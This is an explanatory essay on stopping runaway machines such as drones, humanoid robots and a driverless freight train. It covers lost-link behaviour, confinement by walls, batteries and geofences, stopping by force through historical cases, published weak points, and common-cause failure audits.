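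The Army's mistaken conclusion that the Shadow was no longer flying matters as much as the distance. When a machine goes silent, it may have crashed, landed safely or kept flying, and the silence alone does not show which. If the soldiers had assumed that the Shadow was still flying, they could have drawn a circle around its last known position, with a radius of about 70 miles for each hour of fuel left. A small tracking beacon with its own battery would have narrowed the search, unless it failed along with the main radio.

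### What the machine has to know about itself

A machine that stops itself relies on its own measurements, and a fault can make these wrong. To return home, a drone needs its current position and its home position. If it stored the wrong home position before take-off, it can follow its policy perfectly and still fly to the wrong place. When landing, a drone may hit the ground too fast if it overestimates its height, or cut its motors in the air if it underestimates it.

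Even speed can be hard to measure. ZeloS estimates its speed and position from the rotation and angle of its wheels, assuming that the tyres do not slip. Its motors are powerful enough to make all four tyres slip from a standstill, and the estimated speed is then too high. When a vehicle brakes on ice, its wheels can lock, and the estimated speed then drops to zero while the vehicle is still sliding. Small errors in the estimated position also add up over distance. Bohn and colleagues therefore add a motion sensor to improve the speed estimate and a laser scanner that compares the surroundings with a map to correct the position.

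A legged robot's controller can become dangerous if it relies on a wrong assumption about the robot's body. In 2025, a video showed a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashing violently. Cix Liv, who posted it, said his team had run whole-body control software while the robot's feet were off the ground, according to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*. Nobody had independently verified the clip, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

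Liv's explanation is mechanically plausible. A standing robot corrects a tilt by pushing against the floor. If its feet hang in the air, pushing does not correct the tilt, so the software may command stronger and stronger pushes. A lost-link policy that relies on the same software to balance the robot at a standstill would then keep the legs moving.

A humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 may also have malfunctioned after losing its remote-control connection. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that the robot fell onto its back during a demonstration and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers tried to restrain it and struggled to switch it off. NDTV wrote that the connection had reportedly failed first, and Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) gives the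 same sequence. Both outlets rely on videos that spread online, and neither cites the maker or an engineer.

Other accounts support the thrashing better than the lost link. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) credits footage from the Chinese portal Cnwest. *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident database, mentions "erratic thrashing due to technical failures" without naming a specific cause. An AI system wrote that summary. If the link failed, the robot either had no working response to the loss or had one that did not suit a robot on its back. Otherwise, the fault lay elsewhere and a lost-link policy would not have helped.

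A robot lying on the floor is easier to stop safely than one that is standing, because it has no further to fall. A small separate circuit with its own tilt sensor could cut power to the joints if the body stayed more than 60 degrees from upright for half a second. It would work without the radio or the balancing software. The circuit would have to be switched off for a robot that crawls or does floor exercises, and it would not stop a robot that thrashes while hanging upright with its feet off the ground, as Liv's reportedly did.

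## Limiting where the machine can go and how long it can run

Confinement means deciding beforehand where a machine can go, how fast it can move and how long its energy will last, so that nobody has to act when the machine fails. A wall works even if no person or device detects the fault, whereas a device that makes the machine stop itself can fail if the machine's own measurements are wrong. Confinement limits the harm the machine can do before it stops, and a small battery makes it stop sooner. It is not an off-switch, because it does not let people choose when the machine stops.

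### Walls, cages and tethers

A wall can stop the machine without software, but it has to absorb the machine's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², where *m* is the mass and *v* the speed. The average force on the wall is that energy divided by the distance the wall gives way. The figures below are illustrative.

| Machine | Energy of motion | Barrier gives way by | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 kg robot at 1.5 m/s | 79 J | 5 cm | 1.6 kN, the weight of 160 kg |
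| 2-tonne car at 15 m/s | 225 kJ | 50 cm | 450 kN, the weight of 46 tonnes |
| 50-tonne tank at 10 m/s | 2.5 MJ | 1 m | 2,500 kN, the weight of 255 tonnes |

A securely fixed plastic panel may hold the robot, but the car has nearly 3,000 times as much energy and needs a steel or concrete barrier. After the impact, the motors may keep pushing until the charge runs out, with a force limited by the grip of the wheels or tracks. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the maximum force is about 16 kN for the car and 390 kN for the tank.

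A humanoid can hit a barrier harder by falling than by walking. Agility Robotics' 129-kilogram Digit 5 would have about 145 joules of kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 metres per second. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 joules. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the cells around humanoids are about waist high. A robot 1.81 metres tall that toppled across a one-metre barrier could land with its head and arms on the other side, so people also need to keep back from the barrier.

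A cage fails most easily when someone leaves the gate open. A switch on the gate can stop the machine when someone opens it, but the protection then depends again on the stop working.

The same is true of a light curtain, which only sends a signal. With the Siemens work cell's worst-case response of 1.1 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second could travel about a metre past the curtain before it stopped. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives the standard formula for the distance between curtain and hazard, *S* = *KT* + *C*, where *K* is the approach speed, *T* the response time, and *C* an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach through before the beams detect it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres across, *C* is 128 millimetres. With the same 1.1-second response, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second needs a gap of about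 1.9 metres. If the robot can also move towards the person at 0.5 metres per second, the gap grows to about 2.4 metres.

The Siemens cell also improved the radio stop. Because the robot never left the range of one wireless access point, the researchers could set a shorter watchdog limit than a robot moving between access points would need.

A tether confines a machine without a wall. A robot on a ten-metre rope can reach an area of about 314 square metres. If the tether is also the robot's only power supply, anyone at the socket can cut the power. Tethers can wear through, pull out of their anchors and tangle around furniture, and they don't protect a person inside the circle.

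### Size, shape and speed

A machine can also be too wide for a doorway or unable to climb a kerb. To push a wheel of radius *r* over a step of height *h*, a horizontal force at the axle must reach *W*√(2*rh* − *h*²)/(*r* − *h*), where *W* is the weight on the wheel. For a wheel with a ten-centimetre radius, this force is about 1.7*W* for a five-centimetre step and about 10*W* for a nine-centimetre step. No horizontal push is enough if the step is at least as high as the radius, although a driven wheel with good grip may still pull itself up. Ramps, lowered kerbs, lifts and propped-open doors can let the machine past such barriers.

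Legs make a robot harder to confine. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that Digit 5 fits the aisles, doorways and workstations that people use. This makes the robot easier to deploy, but it also means that an ordinary building does little to contain it.

Capping the machine's speed reduces the energy of a collision wherever the machine goes. Slowing the 70-kilogram robot from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy from 79 joules to 9. "We don't need to impart a lot of energy into this space," Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, told the Wall Street Journal in the report carried by Mint. He said his company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip.

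A software fault can remove a programmed speed limit, but a limit set by the gears is harder to override. A motor that cannot exceed 3,000 turns a minute, driving a 40-centimetre wheel through a 50-to-1 gearbox, moves a robot at no more than about 1.3 metres per second on level ground. Larger wheels or a higher-voltage battery would raise that figure, and a steep hill might drive the wheels faster than the motor does. Legged robots are harder to limit in this way because they may need a very quick step to avoid falling.

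### Batteries and chargers

A battery limits how far a machine can travel, whatever its software does. For example, a robot that draws 250 watts from a 500 watt-hour battery can run for two hours and cover 10.8 kilometres at 1.5 metres per second. An electric car that uses 0.18 kilowatt-hours per kilometre can travel about 330 kilometres on a 60 kilowatt-hour battery, which takes roughly six hours at 15 metres per second.

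For people searching for the machine, the area grows with the square of the time since anyone last knew where it was.

| Time since last known position | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Car at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Within 0.9 km, an area of 2.5 km² | Within 9 km, an area of 250 km² |
| 30 minutes | Within 2.7 km, 23 km² | Within 27 km, 2,300 km² |
| 2 hours | Within 10.8 km, 370 km² | Within 108 km, 37,000 km² |

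These are upper limits, since streets and buildings prevent most machines from travelling in a straight line. A cordon has to allow for the time it takes to set up. If the robot disappeared ten minutes ago and officers need another twenty to get into position, they have to stand 2.7 kilometres from where it was last seen. That circle is 17 kilometres round, and if a street crosses it every 200 metres, they have about 85 streets to block. A small battery limits the search to a radius of 10.8 kilometres, but starting quickly helps far more.

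The battery limits how far the robot can travel more firmly than how long it can run. If the robot draws only 50 watts while standing still, a full charge lasts ten hours, so searchers who find it motionless after three hours cannot assume its battery is flat.

A small battery also does little to limit how long a machine can run if the machine can always reach its charger and recharge itself. The humanoid robot Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine minutes, according to Claims Journal, and techAU describes the charging as autonomous. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that its maker aims for more than 20 hours of work a day.

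Locking the charger until a person approves each charge restores the limit, because a faulty robot would get at most one more run. But a robot on Digit 5's schedule charges about 14 times a day, so a fleet of 100 would need an approval roughly every minute. Staff would probably soon approve requests without checking the robot. A warehouse could instead require one approval per shift, but a faulty robot might then recharge several times before anyone checks it.

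Somebody can still defeat the lock by fitting a larger battery, and a robot with hands might plug itself into an ordinary socket. A maker could publish how far its machine can travel on one charge so that the police know how widely to search, just as it might publish the machine's weak points.

### Geofences with their own equipment

A geofence can cover an area far too large to wall off, but it works only if onboard equipment measures the machine's position correctly and can act on it. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes a NASA prototype called Safeguard that does this separately from a drone's autopilot. It has its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter. It weighs about one pound (450 grams), according to Tech Briefs.

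Before the flight, the user loads the area the drone must stay in and any areas inside it that it must avoid. Safeguard then calculates the distance, ε, that the drone would travel if its motors lost power. Its "terminate" boundary lies ε inside the real one. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard can send a signal that cuts the motors, and the drone should come down before it crosses the real boundary. A "warning" boundary lies further in, at ε multiplied by a factor greater than one, so that the autopilot or pilot has a chance to turn back first.

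These margins reduce the area where the drone can fly. For a drone flying at 10 metres per second at a height of 50 metres, ε is about 32 metres if air resistance and wind are ignored. With a warning factor of 1.5, the drone has to stay 48 metres from the edge to avoid a warning, which leaves 27 per cent of a field 200 metres square. At 5 metres per second and a height of 20 metres, the margin shrinks to 15 metres and the drone can use 72 per cent of the field. Safeguard recalculates its margins during the flight, so a user can gain space by flying lower and slower.

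*On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) applies the same idea to a research drone. Its "critical volume" is the largest part of the permitted space from which the drone would still fall within that space if its motors were off. A separate system cuts the power if the drone leaves the critical volume.

Dill and colleagues proved mathematically that many of Safeguard's core functions correctly determine whether a point lies inside the fence. The proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them, so the team also tested the program on 500 fence shapes with 200 points each. In many of the flight tests, the termination signal made the drone land instead of cutting its motors, to avoid damaging it, so those tests are weaker evidence for cutting the motors. NASA (2020) later reported tests that cut the power of two drones, partly to measure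 how wind and the slowing propellers affect the fall.

A separate unit can still act on a false position. Nearby buildings block or reflect satellite signals, and an attacker can transmit imitations. Motion sensors help the unit reject a sudden jump of 100 metres, but they help less against a slow drift, which at half a metre per second reaches 300 metres in ten minutes. Dill and colleagues therefore allow for a second positioning system, which uses ground transmitters and works only where someone has installed them.

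The unit can also work correctly but enforce a boundary that is in the wrong place. Rounding a latitude in degrees to three decimal places can move a boundary by up to 55 metres. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) lists inaccurate fences among the causes of drones entering forbidden airspace, along with failed satellite receivers, bad weather and faulty actuators.

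### Geofences in the main software

Most commercial drones have a cheaper kind of geofence that runs in the autopilot's software. According to Dill and colleagues, it typically uses the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system, so the fence fails when the autopilot does. Stevens and Atkins (2016), in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, give the same reason for building a geofence separate from the autopilot.

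Software can enforce a boundary well while the equipment works. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a test in which a program called Guardrails gradually took more control of an F-16 jet as it approached a geofence. The program turned the jet parallel to the boundary, then kept it on course while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll it towards the forbidden side. The test is good evidence that a program can override bad commands from a pilot, but it did not include a failure of the program or its sensors.

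A software fence is also easy to change during a journey, which helps when a new danger appears. A map made in the morning could not have kept the delivery robot Dot out of an armed police operation that began later. Someone would have had to draw a new boundary and send it to the robot, and a robot that has lost its link cannot receive it.

### Humanoids leaving their cages

Agility Robotics has used almost every kind of stop on its humanoids and still kept them behind barriers. The company's *Built for the Real World* says the third generation of its Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. Engineers next put a safety computer on board, made the robot come to a controlled stop before losing power, and gave staff a handheld control. Agility judged that these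 measures still could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, so every humanoid it had deployed worked inside a physical enclosure. This admission is more credible because it does not help Agility sell robots.

The pressure to remove the enclosures is mostly commercial. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg in the article carried by Claims Journal that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the enclosures would occupy about 2,800 square metres. The company's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told TecnoAndroid that an enclosure is impractical when a robot stacks pallets that workers have to change, or walks along aisles that people use. Both men have an interest in selling the robots, but enclosures do take up floor space that a warehouse could otherwise use.

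Agility's Digit 5 robot is meant to work near people without a cage. According to techAU, a separate safety controller makes it respond if someone comes too close. The European Union's machinery regulation, which Agility says replaces the current directive in early 2027, permits this approach in principle. It requires an autonomous machine to work inside an enclosed zone, detect people, animals and obstacles that could be at risk, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Detection is a weaker safeguard than a wall in one important respect. If the sensors miss a person, nothing triggers the robot to stop, whereas a wall would still separate them.

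Agility plans to give customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to begin general sales by the end of that year, techAU reports. The ISO standard for such robots may not appear until about May 2028, so some workers could share a floor with Digit 5 before the standard exists. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months and considers the standards nowhere near ready. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems that collect and learn from failures. Cass is more worried about homes, which children, pets and clutter make much less predictable than factories.

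### Fitting the limits to the work

A machine that cannot go anywhere or touch anything is safe but useless. Tech Briefs quotes a similar objection to humanoids that stop whenever a person comes close, since their main value is in handling things.

Robots can still do useful work inside a cage. *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (Automation World, 2025) reports that Digit robots had moved more than 300,000 orders by July 2025 and were available for work 98 to 100 per cent of the time. Agility says they did this behind barriers. The figures do not show how much other work the barriers prevented, or whether caged humanoid robots pay for themselves. Claims Journal reported that Agility had revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025.

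A company can work out what it loses by limiting a machine's energy for a particular task. The example delivery robot uses about 46 watt-hours per kilometre, so a four-kilometre round trip takes about 185 watt-hours. If the company gives it 250 watt-hours instead of 500, the robot can travel 5.4 kilometres, enough for the trip and about a third more. The largest area anyone might have to search for it shrinks from 370 to 92 square kilometres. But the company can no longer serve customers more than two kilometres away, and it has to recharge the robot after every delivery.

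Confinement can also let a machine do work that would otherwise be too dangerous. Dill and colleagues argue that regulators could relax some requirements for a drone that reliably stays over land where it can do little harm, such as empty crop fields or uninhabited delivery corridors. A farmer might then fly the drone beyond anyone's sight, which the American small-drone rules the researchers discuss forbid unless an exception is granted. Confinement over a town would be a much weaker reason to relax requirements, because a drone that falls inside the boundary could still hit someone.

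## Stopping the machine from outside by force

When a machine's built-in stop functions have failed and people can't wait for its battery to run down, they have to stop it by force. They can attack its means of movement, energy supply, sensors, radio link or controller.

| Target | Example | What may keep the machine going |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | A barrier, a net around the rotors, a heavy vehicle in its path | Motors that push until the obstacle gives way |
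| Energy | Disconnecting the battery or shutting off the fuel | Momentum, a slope or a second battery |
| Sensing | Covering the cameras | Software that carries on with other sensors or with none |
| Communication | Jamming the radio link | A computer aboard that needs no link |
| Controller | Wrecking the computer | A backup computer, or motor controllers that hold their last speed |

Covering the cameras or jamming the radio works only if this makes the machine stop, and a machine that has already failed to respond to its own stop controls may keep moving.

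Two aircraft and a freight train that ran away with nobody aboard show how hard it is to stop a machine by force. None of them had an AI system, but they also had no pilot or driver whom their pursuers could warn or shoot.

### The target drone over Palmdale

On 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched a wartime Hellcat fighter, converted into a remotely controlled target, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast. The plane stopped responding to its controllers and turned away from the open ocean towards Los Angeles. The ground transmitter or the plane's receiver may have failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*.

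Two Scorpion interceptors took off from a nearby base to shoot down the drone. Each carried 104 unguided rockets, designed to be fired in large numbers at formations of Soviet bombers. According to the X-Hunters, two enthusiasts who located the crash site in the 1990s, the jets' automatic firing system had one mode for level flight and another for turns. The drone was turning almost constantly, so the crews chose the mode for turns, but a design fault kept the rockets from firing. The crews then fired by hand, but without gun sights, which had been removed because nobody expected pilots with an automatic system to need them.

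All 208 rockets missed. Rockets fired together share the same aiming error, so this was closer to half a dozen separate attempts than to 208. The rockets came down around three towns but injured no one. Shrapnel flew through a living room while a mother and her six-year-old son were at home, and another rocket exploded in front of a moving car. Brush fires threatened an explosives plant, and 500 firefighters needed two days to control them.

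The Hellcat ran out of fuel, cut through three power lines and broke up in the desert eight miles east of Palmdale's airport. The attempt to stop it did far more damage than the drone. But the crews could not know where it would run out of fuel, and it had turned towards Los Angeles more than once.

### The Reaper over Afghanistan

On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely flown aircraft, during a combat mission. The Reaper stayed on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to fire came only after every attempt to regain control had failed.

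Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* draws on a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. According to this account, a missile from an F-15E fighter destroyed the Reaper's engine, and the Reaper's controller then regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the aircraft into a mountainside. The Air Force's own statement is compatible with this account. In it, the Air Force reported that the Reaper hit the side of a mountain but did not describe what the missile did. Shorter accounts usually say that the fighter shot the Reaper down.

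If the leaked account is right, the missile cut the Reaper's power and a person chose where it came down. Without a link to that person, the aircraft might have glided a long way. An aircraft that loses its engine at an altitude of five kilometres and glides ten metres for every metre it sinks can travel 50 kilometres, which may be enough to cross a border.

The fighter's crew had two advantages over the crews at Palmdale. Their missile could steer itself towards the target, and the Reaper was holding its course instead of circling.

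### The freight train in Ohio

On 15 May 2001, a train belonging to the American railway company CSX left a yard near Toledo, Ohio, with nobody aboard. Locomotive 8888 was pulling 47 cars, two of which held molten phenol, a toxic chemical. A Federal Railroad Administration memo, reproduced in Chrontime's *CSX 8888 Runaway Investigation*, explains how the train got away. The copy is probably reliable, because WTOL's *Runaway Train Investigation* describes the same sequence of errors, and WTOL, a local television station, obtained the memo and confirmed its contents.

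The driver saw that he could not stop before a wrongly set track switch. He fully applied the locomotive's own brake and tried to add the dynamic brake, which slows a locomotive by using its motors as generators. He did not finish selecting it, so when he moved the throttle lever to its highest position he got full power instead of full braking. He climbed down while the train was moving at about 8 mph (13 km/h) to set the switch by hand. When he tried to get back on, it had sped up to about 12 mph, and it dragged him 80 feet before he let go.

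The locomotive had an alerter, a kind of watchdog that cuts the power and applies the brakes if the driver fails to respond for about 40 seconds. Applying the locomotive's brake switches the alerter off. The driver had set that brake, which was too weak to hold the train, and so had disabled the device that would have stopped it. The cars' own brakes did not work because the crew had left their air hoses disconnected, which is normal when sorting cars in a yard.

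Two employees drove to the next crossing and tried to board, but the train was already moving at 18 mph. It then ran through a switch set against it, according to The Toledo Blade's *Hollywood widens truth gauge in runaway train flick* (2010). Workers also placed on the track a portable derail, a device that forces wheels off the rails, but the train knocked it aside without slowing.

About 90 minutes after the train left the yard, it passed a siding where another train's crew was waiting with its locomotive uncoupled. The crew chased the runaway train, coupled to its last car at 51 mph (82 km/h) and braked gently to avoid pulling the train apart. The coupling speed is from the federal memo, a better source than EHS Today's *Runaway Train Accident Averted*, which gives about 25 mph.

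The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania man lived the drama that inspired 'Unstoppable'* (2010) gives 4 mph as the normal speed for safe coupling. The force of contact depends on the difference in speed, and the crew had nearly matched the runaway's speed, so the coupling was less violent than that figure makes it sound.

The pursuers slowed the train to about 11 mph but could not stop it. An engine of constant power pulls harder as it slows, because force is power divided by speed. At 11 mph, a locomotive can in principle pull about 4.6 times as hard as at 51 mph, unless its wheels slip. The pursuers' dynamic brake worked best above 40 mph and had little effect below 10. This probably explains why they could remove about 95 per cent of the train's kinetic energy but not the rest.

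Jon Hosfeld, a CSX manager, was waiting at a crossing south of Kenton. He ran beside the locomotive, jumped aboard and shut the throttle. The train had covered 66 miles (106 kilometres) in just under two hours, and all the locomotive's brake shoes had burned away. CSX had prepared another crewed locomotive to go in front of the train if Hosfeld failed.

### What the pursuers needed

| | Hellcat, 1956 | CSX 8888, 2001 | Reaper, 2009 |
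|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuers | Two jets with unguided rockets | A locomotive crew and a man on foot | A fighter with a guided missile |
| Time limit | The drone's fuel | The next sharp curve or town | The border |
| Where it ended | Desert | Fields outside a small town | Remote mountains |
| What ended the run | An empty fuel tank | A man in the cab | A missile, then a regained link |

The train's pursuers knew its route, so they could send a crew to wait beside the line. People chasing a driverless car would have to guess where it would turn, or follow it closely from the start. They would also have less time to stop it, because a city street has people on it from the first minute.

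Matching the machine's speed also makes contact much gentler for road vehicles. A two-tonne car moving at 15 metres per second hits a fixed barrier with 225 kilojoules of energy, but if it catches up with a lorry moving one metre per second slower, the first contact involves about one kilojoule. The lorry can then brake with the car pushing against it. This requires a willing lorry driver, a clear road ahead and enough grip to overcome the car's motors.

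Hosfeld's part of the rescue would be harder to repeat on an autonomous machine. He had a step to land on, a cab to enter and a throttle he knew how to use. A driverless vehicle without pedals or a steering wheel has no comparable controls for someone who climbs in, so pursuers could slow it down and still be unable to stop it.

### Jamming the link and finding the pilot

A remote drone pilot usually needs one radio signal to send commands and another to receive pictures. A jammer drowns out one or both with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the signal from a jammer 200 metres from the drone is 100 times as strong when it arrives as the signal from a pilot's equally powerful transmitter two kilometres away. The jammed drone then follows its lost-link policy, and if it flies home, it may lead the police to its owner.

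The pilot's transmitter also reveals its position. Two receivers in different places can each measure the direction the signal comes from, and the pilot is where the two lines cross. Police can then arrest the pilot or order him to land the drone. As with the stolen tank in San Diego, they can stop the machine through the person controlling it.

Neither jamming nor tracing radio signals works well against a machine that steers itself, because an onboard computer controls it. Jamming can block satellite positioning, but the machine's cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors work without it. Tracing the machine's radio signals may lead to a supervisor, who can help only if the machine still receives the stop command.

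The war in Ukraine has pushed drone builders towards designs that resist jamming. Both armies fly drones that unroll an optical fibre behind them, which carries commands and pictures without radio. These drones still have pilots, who are harder to find because they no longer transmit. Other drones steer themselves over the last part of the flight, after a pilot has picked the target.

Jamming can stop a civilian machine that is designed to stop when it loses its link, if its watchdog works. The Hellcat and the Reaper kept flying after they lost their links, so jamming those links would not have stopped them.

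Jamming can make matters worse. If someone had jammed the Reaper's link, its controller could not have regained the link and steered the aircraft into the mountainside. In a city, a jammer may also block the radios and telephones of the people organising the chase.

### Weak points for strangers to use

The police in Ohio also tried to cut off the train's fuel. Officers with shotguns aimed at a red emergency button on the side of the locomotive, according to Burns (2026), in *CSX SD40-2 8888, "Crazy Eights"*. Three shots hit the fuel cap, which was bigger and also red. Hitting the button probably wouldn't have cut off the fuel either, because somebody has to hold it down for several seconds. The federal memo does not mention the shots, so the story comes from later accounts.

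A button like that suits a railway worker beside a parked locomotive. Designers who expect strangers to stop a moving machine have to give it a weak point that is easy to recognise and reach, and make sure that damaging it stops the machine. Some electric cars have a marked loop of low-voltage cable that firefighters can cut. This opens the contactors and disconnects the main battery, so nobody has to touch a high-voltage wire. A wheeled robot could have a similar loop that, when cut, also lets a spring apply the brake, or an outside lever that applies the brake directly.

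Trains have long had a weak point of this kind. Air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off, so a break in the pipe applies them. If the yard crew in Ohio had connected the air hoses and filled them with air, the pursuers could have stopped the train by letting the air out.

In July 2026, the Californian company Satyress presented ThreeHalves, a robot that uses air pressure in much the same way. It is a horned, centaur-like machine about two metres tall, with mounts for tools such as chainsaws. The Debrief reports that it has air reservoirs in its chest and on its back, and that if they lose pressure, pins lock all its joints. The company's pictures suggest that a knife or a bullet would be enough to trigger this. The robot also has an ordinary emergency stop button. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026), a Newsweek article republished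 by ChinaTechNews, adds that the robot is too big to pass easily through a standard American doorway. Buyers could fit larger horns to keep it out of buildings altogether.

A person nearby steers ThreeHalves by remote control, watching through cameras in its head, according to Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs*. It is relevant here because publishing a robot's weak points would work just as well if the robot steered itself.

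Nobody outside the company has shown that the locks work. Satyress had released only still images, diagrams and descriptions of planned functions, according to *Стартап створив двометрового робота-кентавра*, a Ukrainian news report. The founder acknowledged that the robot was a prototype without working legs, according to *Viral το τρομακτικό ρομπότ-«κένταυρος» με αλυσοπρίονο*, a Greek article from Newsbeast that draws on his New York Post interview.

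A working version would have to solve several problems. A robot whose joints lock in mid-stride may fall over, although this is less likely with four legs than with two. If the pressure takes two seconds to fall far enough, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second will travel three metres before its joints lock. Locking the arms does not stop a chainsaw, so the loss of pressure would also have to cut the robot's power supply to its tools. Anyone using a knife would also have to come within reach of the saw.

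### Vandals and thieves

One objection to publishing weak points is that vandals and thieves can read about them too. A teenager could stop every delivery robot in the neighbourhood for fun, and a thief could stop one to steal the robot or the meal it is carrying.

Publishing a small robot's weak point adds little to the risks the company already faces, because anyone can tip the robot over, throw a coat over its cameras or stand in its way. A good weak point leaves the robot parked and locked, and a thief cannot drive it away if only the company's staff can reset it. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots and publication leads to two malicious stops per robot per year, each costing $30 in staff time. The total is $60,000 a year, or $60 per robot, which the company can compare with the injuries and damage that outsiders could prevent by stopping a robot.

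The objection is stronger when stopping the machine puts someone in danger. A robber could stop a driverless taxi to get at its passenger, or a prankster could stop one in a fast lane. Designers can reduce these risks by having the outside control make the vehicle pull over gradually and keep its doors locked to strangers. But pulling over requires working steering, which may have failed. Such vehicles may therefore be better with two controls, one that lets anybody make the vehicle pull over and one that stops it immediately but requires a rescue tool.

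A security robot is a harder case because a burglar would want to disable it. Its owner may prefer to tell only the police and fire service how to stop it. Such secrets tend to leak, but until then, a bystander whose child is under the robot's wheels will not know how to stop it.

### What force costs

Shots that miss the machine can do harm where they land, as they did in Palmdale. A hit can also be dangerous. Derailing the train in Ohio might have torn open the phenol tanks, and police moved about 100 workers out of a meat-processing factory during one attempt to stop it, according to CBS News' *No One Aboard*. In Findlay, the train passed within 50 feet of some homes, and derailing it there could have been worse than letting it run.

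The energy released by a damaged battery can exceed the machine's kinetic energy. A 60 kilowatt-hour car battery stores 216 megajoules, nearly 1,000 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 15 metres per second. A pierced lithium-ion battery can catch fire, give off toxic smoke and reignite hours after firefighters have put it out. Disconnecting the battery at a cut-point is therefore much safer than piercing it.

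People may also be inside the machine. The brakeman in Ohio feared that the driver had suffered a heart attack at the controls, and sheriff's deputies tried to look into the cab as the train went by. A driverless taxi with nobody in the front may have a passenger asleep in the back. Its pursuers have to check for passengers before they ram it, unless the company can tell them whether anyone is inside.

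The machine keeps moving while people check for passengers and clear the area, but waiting also gives its link a chance to recover. Suppose that in each minute a runaway vehicle has a 2 per cent chance of hitting someone and its link has a 5 per cent chance of recovering. If nobody intervenes, the chance that it hits someone before the link recovers is about 2/(2 + 5), or 29 per cent. Ramming it at once is better if that is sure to stop it and carries only a 10 per cent risk of hurting anyone. On an emptier road, where the vehicle's chance of hitting someone is 0.5 per cent a minute, the risk of waiting falls to about 9 per cent, and following the vehicle without ramming it is slightly better.

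## Checking that no single cause defeats every stop

If all of a machine's own stops fail, it has to be stopped by outside force, so designers need to find out beforehand whether one event could disable them all. Engineers call this common cause analysis. Safety standards often require it, according to *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which presents a program that helps engineers do it. The paper's example is an aircraft engine that bursts and throws debris into several other components at once. A single cause can also produce failures one after another. If water gets into a delivery robot's battery compartment, it might shut down the radio first and reach the stop button's wiring a few minutes later.

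### Auditing a delivery robot

The auditor first lists every way of stopping the machine. For each one, she works back from the wheels to whoever or whatever triggers the stop and writes down everything that has to work in between, including power supplies, radios, processors, sensors, software and people. Sakharov's study of accelerator safety at CERN, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), adds environmental conditions, mechanical supports and maintenance procedures.

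The table applies this to an invented delivery robot that runs almost all of its software on one computer.

| Stop | Power | Radio | Processor and its updates | Sensor | Person | If the main computer freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | None | None | None | None | Somebody within reach | Works |
| Supervisor's stop command | Main battery | Mobile network | Main computer | None | Supervisor | Fails |
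| Self-stop after a lost link | Main battery | None | Main computer | None | None | Fails |
| Geofence | Main battery | Satellite signals | Main computer | Satellite receiver | None | Fails |
| Van parked across its path | The van's own | Phone call to the crew | None | None | Crew nearby | Works if the crew arrives in time |

The main battery appears in three rows, but it is a minor worry because a spring closes this robot's brake when the power fails. The main computer is a serious worry because three of the five stops fail if it freezes while the motor controllers hold their last speed. The supervisor's command reaches the robot, but no program reads it. The timer that should detect a lost link runs on the same computer, so it stops counting. The geofence program stops comparing the robot's position with the map. The supervisor then has to rely on a passer-by or a nearby van to stop the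 robot. A faulty software update could cause the same failure in every robot in the fleet on one night.

The maker can give the radio stop its own receiver, move the timer to a small separate microcontroller, and let both cut the motor power through the relay that the button already uses. A frozen computer then disables only the geofence. But the button, the radio stop and the timer now depend on one relay, and a current that welds its contacts shut would defeat all three. A second relay in series would deal with this weakness. Because a change can introduce a new shared cause of failure, as this one did, the maker has to repeat the audit after every change.

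Several radio links can also share a weak point. The handset of the rescue robot *Athena* uses three links, but all three run on a single circuit board at each end. If the robot's receiver board freezes while its output still permits movement, none of the links can stop the robot.

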